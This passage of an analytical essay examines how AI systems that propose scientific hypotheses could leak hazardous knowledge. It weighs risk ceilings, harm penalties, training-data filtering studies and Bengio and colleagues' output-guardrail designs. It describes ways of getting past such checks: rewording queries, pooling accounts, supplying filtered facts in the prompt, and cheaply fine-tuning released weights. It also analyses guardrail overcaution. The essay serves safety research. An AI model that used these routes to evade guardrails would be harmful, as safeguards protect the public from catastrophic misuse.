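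People can also create dependence by trying repeatedly. The rate of one hazardous query in 10,000 applies to ordinary users, but someone looking for a particular hypothesis will ask about little else. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting past the check, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A check that recognised the idea whatever the wording would be much harder to get past this way.

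Using two different checks would help a great deal if a developer could make them independent. If each missed 1% of hazardous hypotheses and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in 10,000, the rate needed in the example. But if the second check missed half of what got past the first, the combined miss rate would be 0.5%, and the probability of a leak over a million queries would be 39%. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes supplementing the Scientist AI Predictor with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". How much these controls add depends on how independent they are. Two AI models that learned from the same data may both fail to identify why a new mechanism is dangerous, and a human expert may fail for the same reason.

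### Why a leak is worse than most mistakes

Nobody can make a reader forget a hypothesis. Esvelt points out that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a technological information hazard. A developer who discovers a leak can fix the check that missed it, but this prevents only later leaks.

Because a withheld answer can still be released later, waiting can be better than either releasing it now or withholding it forever. Suppose that an answer has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case it would save 20 lives, and a 10% chance of being hazardous, in which case it would cause 100 deaths. Releasing it now saves 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 lives on average. If a year of study would settle whether it is hazardous, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 18 lives, then waiting and releasing the answer only if it is harmless saves 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 lives on average. If we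 had compared immediate release only with withholding the answer forever, we would have chosen immediate release. Waiting helps only if someone actually does the study, and secrecy can make that harder, as it did with the botulinum toxin.

A hypothesis is also easy to copy, so the harm formula has to include everyone who may eventually see the answer, and the person who asked may be the least dangerous of them. Esvelt gives the example of a paper on the laboratory assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Specialists already knew that such work was feasible, but news coverage made the implications clear to everyone else. Esvelt regards each further citation of a public hazard as a small contribution to a tragedy of the commons, and left the references out of one paragraph for this reason.

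Harmless answers can also combine into a hazardous one. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous. Suppose an attack requires five facts, and an attacker has a 10% chance of working out each missing fact alone. With all five missing, the chance of success is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Each fact the system supplies multiplies that chance by ten, so three facts raise it to 1%. The third fact adds the most, at 0.9 percentage points. A check that allowed any answer adding less than one percentage point would therefore release all three and make the attack 1,000 times more likely to succeed.

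Here too, a limit on each answer does not limit the total. The check could record what each user has already learned, but users can open several accounts or pool their answers, and some of the facts may come from a library. A developer can't easily solve the problem by lowering the limit either. If the total risk from a million answers is held to 1%, each answer's equal share is one in 100 million, and nobody can estimate a risk that finely. Most answers would use none of their share, so the developer could reserve the whole 1% for answers on dangerous subjects, but would still need to keep a running total for the entire deployment.

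### Which standard the total should meet

Even a perfect count would not settle how much risk is acceptable. One view is that a system should release an answer whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Paul Keim, a member of the US biosecurity board, claimed that misuse of the modified H5N1 virus was unlikely. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* asks whether this made it reasonable to ignore the possibility, and cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's explanation that consequentialism multiplies each possible benefit by its probability. On this reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths counts as ten deaths, so an answer that carries that risk but would save eleven people is worth releasing.

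The verdict depends on numbers nobody knows. If expected deaths could be anywhere from 640 to 640,000, a programme that would save 10,000 people could be excellent or terrible. The developer also profits from answering, which gives it a reason to prefer the lower figure. Defenders of the standard can rightly reply that any decision involves a rough estimate and that it is better to write the estimate down. But an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 is a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

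A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe reduces the temptation to accept more risk in exchange for more useful answers. A developer might decide, for example, that the system may add no more than 0.1% to the chance of a catastrophe over its lifetime, however useful its answers are. Bengio and colleagues' safety threshold is such a ceiling, expressed in log-odds. They call it a normative choice that people must make, and their theorem does not determine where to set it.

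Whether a system stays under a risk ceiling can depend on how people define the catastrophe. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in the H5N1 dispute, since publication could help someone misuse the virus while secrecy could hinder the monitoring of natural strains. If a system adds 0.2% to the chance of a deliberate epidemic and lowers the chance of a natural one by 0.5%, it exceeds a 0.1% ceiling on deliberate epidemics but easily meets the same ceiling on epidemics of any kind. The risks allowed under ceilings for single developers also add up, so if ten developers each used the full 0.1%, the total would be about 1%.

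Esvelt thinks some research ideas could be too hazardous to share publicly in any form, and recommends confidential review before certain experiments begin. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, set a stricter test than a balance of harm and benefit, though they don't propose banning whole subjects. Drawing on the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics, they require that an experiment's benefits offset its risks and that no safer method could achieve those benefits. A theory sampler held to this test would withhold a hazardous hypothesis whenever a less hazardous answer would meet the user's need. Esvelt gives the example of the horsepox researchers, who might have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from.

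A ban is attractive because nobody has to estimate the harm of each answer. But it needs a boundary, and Lewis and colleagues deny that biology has "bright lines" between information that is only harmful and information that is safe to share. Even a discovery about how a common medicine works could help an attacker get around that medicine. A ban broad enough to cover such discoveries would remove much of medicine, including research on defences. If the ban were narrow, it would cover only the hazards people have already thought of, while a theory sampler is meant to find things they haven't.

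For a system whose mistakes are permanent, a cap on the total risk of catastrophe from its deployment seems the best main standard, because it limits the damage if the benefits are overestimated. The definition of catastrophe should include disasters that withholding knowledge would make more likely. Developers can then weigh expected harm against expected benefit to decide which answers justify using part of the risk allowed under the cap. Bans make sense for a few subjects in which the worst outcome is extreme and very few people have a legitimate need for the answer.

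### The claims a complete safety case would make

A developer who wanted to show that a theory sampler keeps the risk from hazardous knowledge acceptably low would have to support all of the following claims with evidence:

1. The safety case names the catastrophes it covers, the period it covers and the highest total risk it accepts, and it explains why abstention is a safe baseline.
2. The expected number of queries, and the share that would yield a hazardous hypothesis, allow for people who go looking for one.
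3. The check's miss rate is low enough for that number of queries, including for new kinds of hazard and for reworded questions.
4. Where the case relies on several safeguards, tests show how often they fail together.
5. The chance that a leak leads to a catastrophe takes account of everyone the answer could reach, and gives credit to access controls and outside safeguards only where they demonstrably work.
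6. Any reduction for rediscovery reflects what attackers would learn by themselves, and not what the same system or a rival might tell them.
7. Any reduction for defence rests on a fix that defenders can find and spread before attackers act.
8. The combined effect of all answers, across users and over time, stays below the accepted total.
9. Someone with the necessary expertise reviews what the system withholds, and can pass it to the people who need it.
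10. The case would still hold if the most uncertain estimates turned out to be wrong by as much as past estimates of similar risks have differed.

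## Removing hazardous theories from the data, the prior or the model

A safety case would be much easier to write if the system had no hazardous hypotheses to release. Developers could try to arrange this before anyone asks a question by lowering the prior probabilities of hazardous theories, deleting the data that support them, or building a system whose model covers only one field.

### Penalising harmful theories

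A theory sampler scores each theory by its prior times its likelihood. A developer could add a third factor, which shrinks as the theory becomes more dangerous:

penalised probability(T) ∝ prior(T) × likelihood(D|T) × e^(−k × harm(T))

Here harm(T) is an estimate of the damage someone could do with theory T, and k sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty would still let the probabilities of harmless theories rise, whereas a cap on every theory's probability would also hold back useful ones.

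Suppose a chemist wants to know whether it is safe to heat a certain substance. The evidence gives a probability of 0.8 to the theory that heating it releases a deadly gas. A poisoner could use that theory, so the designers penalise it by a factor of e^−5, or about 1/148. Its probability falls to

(0.8 × 0.0067) / (0.8 × 0.0067 + 0.2) ≈ 0.026

Now suppose the experiment has a 0.5 chance of hurting someone if the theory is true and a 0.01 chance otherwise. The honest estimate of the danger is

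0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.40

and the penalised estimate is

0.026 × 0.5 + 0.974 × 0.01 ≈ 0.023

A chemist who would have cancelled the experiment at 40% may well go ahead at 2.3%, and a safety check that blocks anything above 5% would approve it. The system now underestimates the danger it most needs to warn people about. A more dangerous theory would get a larger penalty, which would make the error larger.

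The penalty doesn't hide the theory very well either. A poisoner can keep drawing theories from the sampler until the dangerous one turns up.

| Penalty factor | Probability of the theory | Chance that it turns up in 100 draws | Estimated danger of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | almost 100% | 40% |
| e^−2 | 0.35 | almost 100% | 18% |
| e^−5 | 0.026 | 93% | 2.3% |
| e^−10 | 0.0002 | 2% | 1.0% |

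A penalty strong enough to hide the theory from a persistent user also removes almost all of the warning, because the danger the system reports falls to about 1%, the level it would report if the theory were certainly false.

The designers would also need to know harm(T) before they could apply the penalty. For a new theory, they would have to ask an AI system, and that system would need unpenalised probabilities for which theories are true, because the harm someone can do with a theory depends on how the world works. If the designers used those probabilities to judge harm but showed users a penalised set, they would be giving the chemist a number they knew to be false. Withholding the answer would be better, because the chemist would at least know that the question was still open.

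### Why the inputs have to be neutral

Such a penalty would violate Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the prior be neutral. Their 2026 paper extends this requirement to the dataset, so that the prior and the data are both "purely epistemic inputs", and lists it as one of the four ingredients of the safety argument. They worry that someone could engineer the prior or the data so that even a perfectly trained Predictor steers the world towards harm. Someone who adds a harm penalty has a better motive, but is also shaping the system's beliefs for the effects those beliefs will have.

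The paper's formal test for consequence-invariance would not detect a prior that penalises harmful theories, because the test takes the prior as given and the honest posterior passes whatever the prior is. The paper also uses the posterior to measure how much harm a Predictor would do. In the chemist's case, a developer who penalised the prior would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about 18, and the system could look safe as a result. People have to check separately that the prior is neutral.

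A harm penalty is also a preference, like giving cats double weight when training a program to recognise them. It may be a good preference, but Bengio and colleagues want any such preference put in the Scaffold, where people can read and audit it.

### Filtering what the system learns from

Deleting data distorts the system's probabilities less than penalising a theory does. The system has less evidence but still weighs it in the normal way, so its probabilities can be correct given that evidence.

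In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it learns. They wanted models that knew little about biological weapons, and used less harmful knowledge of related topics as a stand-in for knowledge of such weapons. Their filter first searched each document for terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on those topics. About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so the filter kept them.

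In the stricter version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second AI model checked the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the sensitive topics, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of training, but the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps. Further training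 on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

These models were not strong even before filtering. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on a public multiple-choice test, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. To reduce the effect of such guessing, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but the results are still weak evidence about models that know much more.

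A finer filter can remove individual tokens and leave the rest of a document in place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this gives a better trade-off than deleting whole documents, works without perfect labels, and becomes more effective as models grow. They still consider filtering imprecise. Ideally it would remove only what makes a model better at dangerous tasks, but their classifier removes anything related to the subject matter of those tasks, which may include information a doctor needs.

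O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering works for some dangers and not others. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents. This is encouraging for hazardous hypotheses that someone has already published, but a new hypothesis doesn't come from any document that could be filtered out.

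### Filtering in biology models

Developers of biology models already filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others). The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it further on the missing genomes, but with no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, they couldn't tell how much the filter had achieved.

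Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison by training their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Such models learn to fill in missing parts of proteins, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers scored the predictions by how closely their ranking of mutations matched the ranking from laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

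The unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. The score of the model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071, 36% as much. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally. The filter therefore had a larger effect in larger models, as Rathi and Radford found for language models.

Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, made models with 650 million parameters worse at filling in viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, made the decline only about 1.6 times as large. If this holds elsewhere, a developer could protect against much of a known danger while deleting very little data.

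The protection did not last once the researchers trained the models on the data they had removed. Less than $80 of computing restored almost all the lost performance, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues describe this conclusion as a possible information hazard itself. They published it because people need to know that filtering is not enough, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

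None of these scores measures danger directly. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects this kind of performance with biological risk.

### Whether the system would work out what is missing

A filter that removes every statement of a dangerous fact may still leave behind everything needed to infer it. In the same way, if someone deletes one figure from a spreadsheet row but leaves the total, anyone can work out the missing figure.

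By 2024, language models could sometimes infer facts that their training data never stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could afterwards identify the unnamed city as Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

A Scientist AI is meant to be much better at this, because its main job is to infer hidden causes. Bengio and colleagues expect the best explanations of the data to rely on facts nobody observed directly, since one such fact can explain many separate records. They also require the Explainer to consider whether each reported claim is true. Suppose a filter removes a dangerous paper but misses a news story saying that its authors had found a way to evade a particular vaccine. The system must then consider that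 the story may have been written because the claim is true, and use everything else it has learned to estimate how likely the claim is.

How much a filter achieves depends on how much of the evidence it removes. Suppose again that a hazardous theory starts with a probability of one in a million, and that the data contain eight independent findings, each ten times more probable if the theory is true. Together they raise its probability to 99%. If three of the findings come from papers that mention the danger, and the filter deletes them, the theory still has a probability of 9%. The filter would have to delete six of the eight to bring it down to 0.01%. But the five findings it left in might be routine measurements in papers about something else, with no suspicious words, and the developer would have to know the theory already to recognise them as evidence for it.

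So far, the protein experiments give only limited support to the worry that models can work out what was removed. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out some virus families, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had depended on direct examples. Filtering also hurt larger models more, whereas one might expect it to hurt them less if models could easily work out what was missing.

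Training on permitted data restored some of the lost performance, however. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model on viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of tests with proteins unrelated to those in the further training. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still performed better than the filtered one.

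These models fill in missing pieces rather than search for explanations, so a good theory sampler would probably recover more. Today's strongest AI systems can also find dangerous things that were never in their data. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 were new, so no filter could have deleted a description of them.

Developers could try to mislead the system by planting false information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their language models by having another AI model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors. This method worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on sensitive questions, perhaps by making them more familiar with the vocabulary. The method should work even less well on a Scientist AI, which would record each false document as a claim that somebody made and weigh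 it against the rest of the evidence.

A Scientist AI might notice that its data had been filtered. Bengio and colleagues' mathematical model covers how each observation came to be in the dataset, as well as its content. An ideal reasoner could see that papers on one subject stop abruptly, or that many surviving papers cite the same missing one, and infer that somebody had removed something dangerous. This inference could make its harm estimates suitably cautious in that area, but it could also show a user where to look for the removed material.

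Filtering also fits poorly with the accuracy argument's assumptions. Bengio and colleagues require the data to become increasingly informative about how the world works, and they assume that nobody has adversarially selected the data to produce a particular effect through the system's answers. A safety filter deliberately makes the data less informative, and it selects data to produce such an effect, although with good intentions.

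If a filter removed the evidence about the deadly gas and the theory's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the chemist would see the estimated danger of the experiment fall from 40% to about 6%. That estimate would follow from the data the system had, but it would be much too low.

### Models that know only one field

A developer could also train a system on a single subject, or distil it from a general one by training a smaller model on selected outputs of the larger. This excludes more than filtering does, because the system learns only what falls within that subject. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend this approach mainly for agents. A program that knows only how to drive a car is unlikely to escape human control, because it knows nothing about persuading people or breaking into computers. They think some risk remains, since several narrow systems might collude.

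Restricting a model to a narrow domain protects people from the system itself much better than from other people who misuse it, because a narrow biology model can still output hazardous biological information. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied are about as narrow as a model can be, and the researchers still warn that misuse of such models could help someone design dangerous pathogens.

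Restricting a system to one field limits the number of hazards it can reveal. If each of 20 fields contained five hazardous hypotheses, a general system could reveal all 100, but a system for one field could reveal only five. This would make users less likely to find a hazard by accident. Someone planning an attack, however, would choose the system for the relevant field and could get any other information they needed from a textbook or a general chatbot.

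A narrow system would miss discoveries that depend on combining fields. Some of these would be hazardous, but many would be valuable, such as a medical use for a material that only physicists know about. A narrow system would also be bad at estimating harm. The probability that an answer leads to an epidemic depends on who might misuse it, what equipment they could get, and how quickly health services would respond, and a model trained only on protein data would have no information about these factors.

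A filtered system has a similar weakness, because it may not recognise a dangerous answer about something it has never learned. The 2025 paper says that an AI system used as a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. A developer could meet this requirement with two systems. A filtered or narrow system would propose hypotheses to users, and an unfiltered one would estimate the harm of releasing each hypothesis, without ever showing users its own theories. The developer would have to guard the unfiltered system closely because it would contain all the dangerous knowledge, but far fewer people would need access to it.

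### What survives if the weights are released

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the model without the developer's other safeguards. Many developers of biology models publish their weights, and thieves could steal weights that are kept private. A safeguard that limits what the model learns may still work on a copy, because whatever the original didn't learn is also missing from the copy.

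| | What it protects against | What it distorts | If the weights are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm penalty | A user who draws only a few theories | The probability of every penalised theory, and every warning that depends on it | Anyone can delete a penalty applied by separate code; one built in by training might last longer |
| Data filtering | Known hazards that few documents describe | Knowledge of the filtered subject, including its legitimate uses | The gap remains until someone supplies the missing data |
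| Narrow model | Loss of control, and hazards from other fields | Anything that needs several fields, including estimates of harm | Hazards from its own field remain available |

The evidence of lasting effects is strongest for filtering, but the cost of undoing it depends on whether somebody already has the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the further training that O'Brien and colleagues tested would cost about $50 if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset is the real obstacle. The one they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and they think a truly dangerous version would take more expertise. This argument is weaker for protein models because most of the relevant data are public.

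A user can also get around a filter without changing the weights, by supplying the missing information in the question. In a test with 1,000 questions, the filtered language models did well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage hardly needs the model. This doesn't apply to a theory sampler, which is meant to find explanations that are not written in the material it receives. Someone could give it unpublished measurements on a filtered subject and ask what explains them.

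O'Brien and colleagues blocked much of this by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. But every combination they tried failed when someone both trained the model further and supplied the relevant passages. Circuit breaking would also suit a Scientist AI poorly, because the system would need to process dangerous subjects to warn people about them.

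A filtered model can still use information it receives, which is an advantage if the developer keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a restricted database only when it is working for a trusted user. A vaccine laboratory could then get full answers from the same model that can tell a stranger very little about the filtered subjects. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network. The developer can remove that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users.

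Filtering would be easier to build into a Scientist AI than into most systems, because Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch and contextualisation already has to process every document. A developer could label sensitive documents at the same stage. Filtering would be worth doing for a version that many people can use, as long as a separate, unfiltered Predictor estimates the harm. It would not make the public version's weights safe to release, because the better the system explains data, the less a user would have to supply to recover a missing theory.

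## The output guardrail in the Scientist AI proposals

Even when developers filter a system's data carefully, a guardrail still has to judge each answer before anyone reads it. Bengio and his collaborators have described three versions of this guardrail. The 2024 version blocks risky actions by an AI agent, the 2025 version also covers questions, answers and experiments, and the 2026 version compares the predicted harm of answering with that of abstaining.

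### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to put an upper bound on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote that member. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, its estimate can't be lower than the true probability.

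Almost any action looks deadly under some far-fetched theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and use the theory with the highest product. Suppose an AI agent proposes to open a valve in a factory, and the evidence leaves three theories about what is in the pipe.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if true | Posterior × chance of harm |
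|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Steam | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0045 |
| Poisonous gas | 0.01 | 90% | 0.0090 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 1.4% chance of harm. The gas theory has the highest product, so the cautious method uses that theory's estimate of 90%. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would let the agent open the valve if it used the average, but would stop the agent if it used the cautious estimate.

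In the proof that this method works, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior once there is enough evidence. If another theory has a higher product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, it must predict a higher probability of harm than the true theory does, because its posterior is lower. The true probability of harm is therefore no higher than the estimate the guardrail uses.

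The proof assumes that the prior gives the true theory some probability and that every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. It doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Until there is enough, a true theory with a posterior of one in a million would rank below the gas theory, even if the true theory predicted certain disaster.

Observations of the real world are rarely independent, so the paper also proves a weaker result without assuming independence. The proof relies on the true theory's posterior being unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. For any small δ, the probability that the posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below a twentieth of the prior.

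The guardrail can then rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. When the true theory is on the list, the highest estimate of harm from any listed theory is at least as high as the true probability. In the factory example, with α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the water and steam theories and estimates a 5% probability of harm. With α = 0.005, it also keeps the gas theory, which raises the estimate to 90%.

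How small α has to be depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows. Under a simplicity prior, a true theory that takes 40 bits to state has a prior of about one in a trillion, so with δ = 0.05 the guarantee requires α to be below about one in 22 trillion. Nearly every theory that the evidence has not ruled out could then block an action. For almost any answer to a question about new science, at least one of those theories would probably predict disaster.

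Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a simulation. An agent played a slot machine with ten levers for up to 25 rounds, learning from each payout how the other levers were likely to pay. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so safety conflicted with profit. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost every lever, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With α in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

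The paper lists six open problems, including overcaution, how to find the cautious theory quickly, how to work with theories that describe only part of the world, and how to assign a probability to a harm described in ordinary language. The later designs make progress on the last two, because the Explainer proposes partial theories and the designers can state the harm in ordinary language. But the 2026 rule averages over theories and relies on a conservative threshold for its caution, so the 2024 guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

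### Checks on questions, answers and experiments

In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious about what safety rules mean. The world model generates plausible interpretations of a rule, and the inference machine estimates the probability that an output violates at least one of them. If the probability is too high, the guardrail rejects the output.

Suppose the rule is "do not help anyone start an epidemic". On a narrow reading it forbids only instructions, and on a broad reading it also forbids explaining what makes a disease spread. Such an explanation might have a 1% chance of violating the rule on the narrow reading and a 60% chance on the broad one. The guardrail would reject the explanation as long as the broad reading was plausible, even if most people preferred the narrow one.

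The guardrail also becomes stricter when its estimate is uncertain. If the limit is 1% and the estimate is 0.5%, but the confidence interval extends to 3%, a cautious guardrail rejects the output. More computing power can narrow this interval when the uncertainty comes from imperfect training, but it cannot supply facts missing from the data.

When Scientist AI answers a question, a second instance of it judges whether revealing the answer might cause harm or violate an ethical constraint. The second instance can't alter the answer, so it doesn't distort the probabilities as a harm penalty would. Both instances have the same gaps in their knowledge, so the second's judgment is not independent. It is useful because it works on a different problem, predicting what people will do with the first instance's explanation of the data.

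The check on questions rejects premises that are contradictory or extremely improbable. Bengio and colleagues say improbable premises are risky because numerical errors grow and because a capable AI system with conflicting instructions might find a convoluted interpretation that gets around a safety rule. The guardrail could also refer difficult cases to a person.

Setting one limit for every premise would be hard because detail alone makes a premise improbable. Any particular record of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, and a full set of laboratory measurements has a far lower one. A fixed limit could therefore reject the careful, detailed questions that scientists ask. It would also miss most of the hazardous questions, since a question such as what makes a known virus spread involves no improbable premise.

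Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further restrictions for a public version. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position. The second restriction makes it harder to get a plan from the system, but a hazardous hypothesis is usually a statement of fact about nature, which users could still ask about. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore also want another instance of the system to filter out questions whose answers are likely to cause significant harm.

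In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues use Scientist AI as a guardrail on the generator that proposes experiments, because the criterion for choosing them does not account for danger. The generator samples experiments with a probability that rises with their expected information gain, which measures how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. An experiment that would settle whether a bird flu virus could spread between mammals might score very highly. People carry out the sampled experiments and add the results to the data.

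This check happens before anyone has the result, which is an advantage when the result could be hazardous knowledge. It should therefore cover what the experiment might reveal as well as laboratory accidents. Suppose an experiment is physically harmless but has a 50% chance of confirming a dangerous mechanism. A guardrail that checked only the procedure would approve the experiment, and the researchers would learn the result from their own instruments without asking the system anything further.

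The full design is still a long-term plan. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning existing language models to estimate risks and give short explanations. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. Such a guardrail may therefore come into use well before a Scientist AI that proposes its own theories.

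### Releasing an answer as an intervention

The 2024 guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit. That rule works poorly for answers because many harms have a substantial probability whatever the system says. If the chance of a serious epidemic in the next decade were already above the limit, the guardrail would have to block every answer, even one about goose migration. Bengio and colleagues (2026) solve this by measuring how much an answer adds to the risk.

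The rule treats the release of an answer as an intervention, so the Predictor estimates what would follow if the output were set to a certain value. If it instead treated the release as an ordinary observation, its harm estimate would be too low, because a guarded system normally releases only answers that seem safe, and the release would therefore be evidence that the answer was harmless. An intervention carries no such evidence and can change the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past, so publishing a claim about a virus does not make the claim any more likely to be true.

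When a user asks a question, the Scaffold first obtains the Predictor's answer. It then asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have chosen, if the system releases that answer, and for the probability of H if it abstains. The excess is

excess = log-odds of H if the system releases the answer − log-odds of H if it abstains

If the excess is at or above a threshold α (unrelated to the α in the 2024 paper), the Scaffold returns "no prediction". A negative excess counts as zero, so the system releases answers that make H less likely.

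Benefits affect the result only if they change the probability of H. If H is an epidemic, the rule counts the preparations a vaccine laboratory makes after reading the answer, but not a treatment for an unrelated illness, however many lives it would save.

The estimate can depend on the circumstances, including earlier questions. The Predictor has no memory between queries, so the Scaffold has to supply this history. Without it, the estimate could not reflect that a user already has four of the five facts needed for an attack.

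### A hazardous hypothesis under the 2026 rule

Suppose a hypothesis identifies the mechanism behind some natural process, and a few people could use it to cause a catastrophe. A user asks how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and the Predictor estimates a probability of 0.9. The Scaffold then queries the Predictor about the catastrophe, and the Predictor estimates its probability at one in a thousand if the system releases the answer and one in a million if it abstains.

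The log-odds are about −6.9 with release and −13.8 with abstention, so the excess is 6.9. With a threshold of 1, the Scaffold withholds the answer. The user doesn't learn that the hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, and the Predictor's own estimate stays the same.

Another answer might raise the probability of a different harm from 0.20 to 0.30. The log-odds would rise from −1.39 to −0.85, an excess of 0.54, so the Scaffold would release this answer. Yet it would add 10 percentage points to the probability of harm, about 100 times as much as the first answer would have. If the two harms were equally severe, the system would have released the answer with the higher expected harm and blocked the other.

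The rule behaves this way because log-odds measure proportional change. The first answer made its harm about 1,000 times as likely, and the second made its harm only 1.5 times as likely. The table gives the highest probability of harm an answer could cause without reaching the threshold.

| Probability of harm if the system abstains | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
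| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 40% |

A single threshold is therefore very strict about rare catastrophes and lenient about common harms. This is reasonable if the rare event would kill millions and the common one would injure a few people, but the rule does not account for severity. Designers have to set the threshold separately for each harm, based on its severity and how likely it already is. Suppose they would accept an increase of one in 100,000 in the probability of a disaster. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance without the answer, the right threshold is about 2.4. If it already has a 20% chance, the right threshold is about 0.00006, and no one can estimate risks that precisely.

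The definition of the harmful event matters just as much. If the designers define H as "any serious epidemic this century" and that event already has a 20% probability, a hypothesis that raises it by a tenth of a percentage point has an excess of about 0.006 and passes easily. The same hypothesis had an excess of 6.9 when H was a specific catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance. Narrow definitions make the guardrail more sensitive, so designers would need to list specific catastrophes and check for each one.

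The rule can also be too sensitive. An answer that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million has an excess of 2.3, although it adds almost nothing to the total danger. Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, mainly to avoid infinite log-odds, and this also limits the oversensitivity. The choice of floor determines which catastrophes the guardrail can detect. A floor of one in ten million would reduce the excess in this example to zero, but a floor of one in a thousand would do the same to the hazardous hypothesis, and the system would release it.

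Comparing log-odds cancels some of the Predictor's errors. If the Predictor underestimates the risk by a factor of ten both with and without the answer, the excess is still about 6.9. Errors about the answer's effect do not cancel, so Bengio and colleagues want designers to set the threshold low enough to allow for them. For example, designers who would accept a tenfold increase in the odds (2.3), but think the Predictor may be wrong by a factor of three (1.1), should set the threshold at about 1.2.

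### Hazards unlike anything in the data

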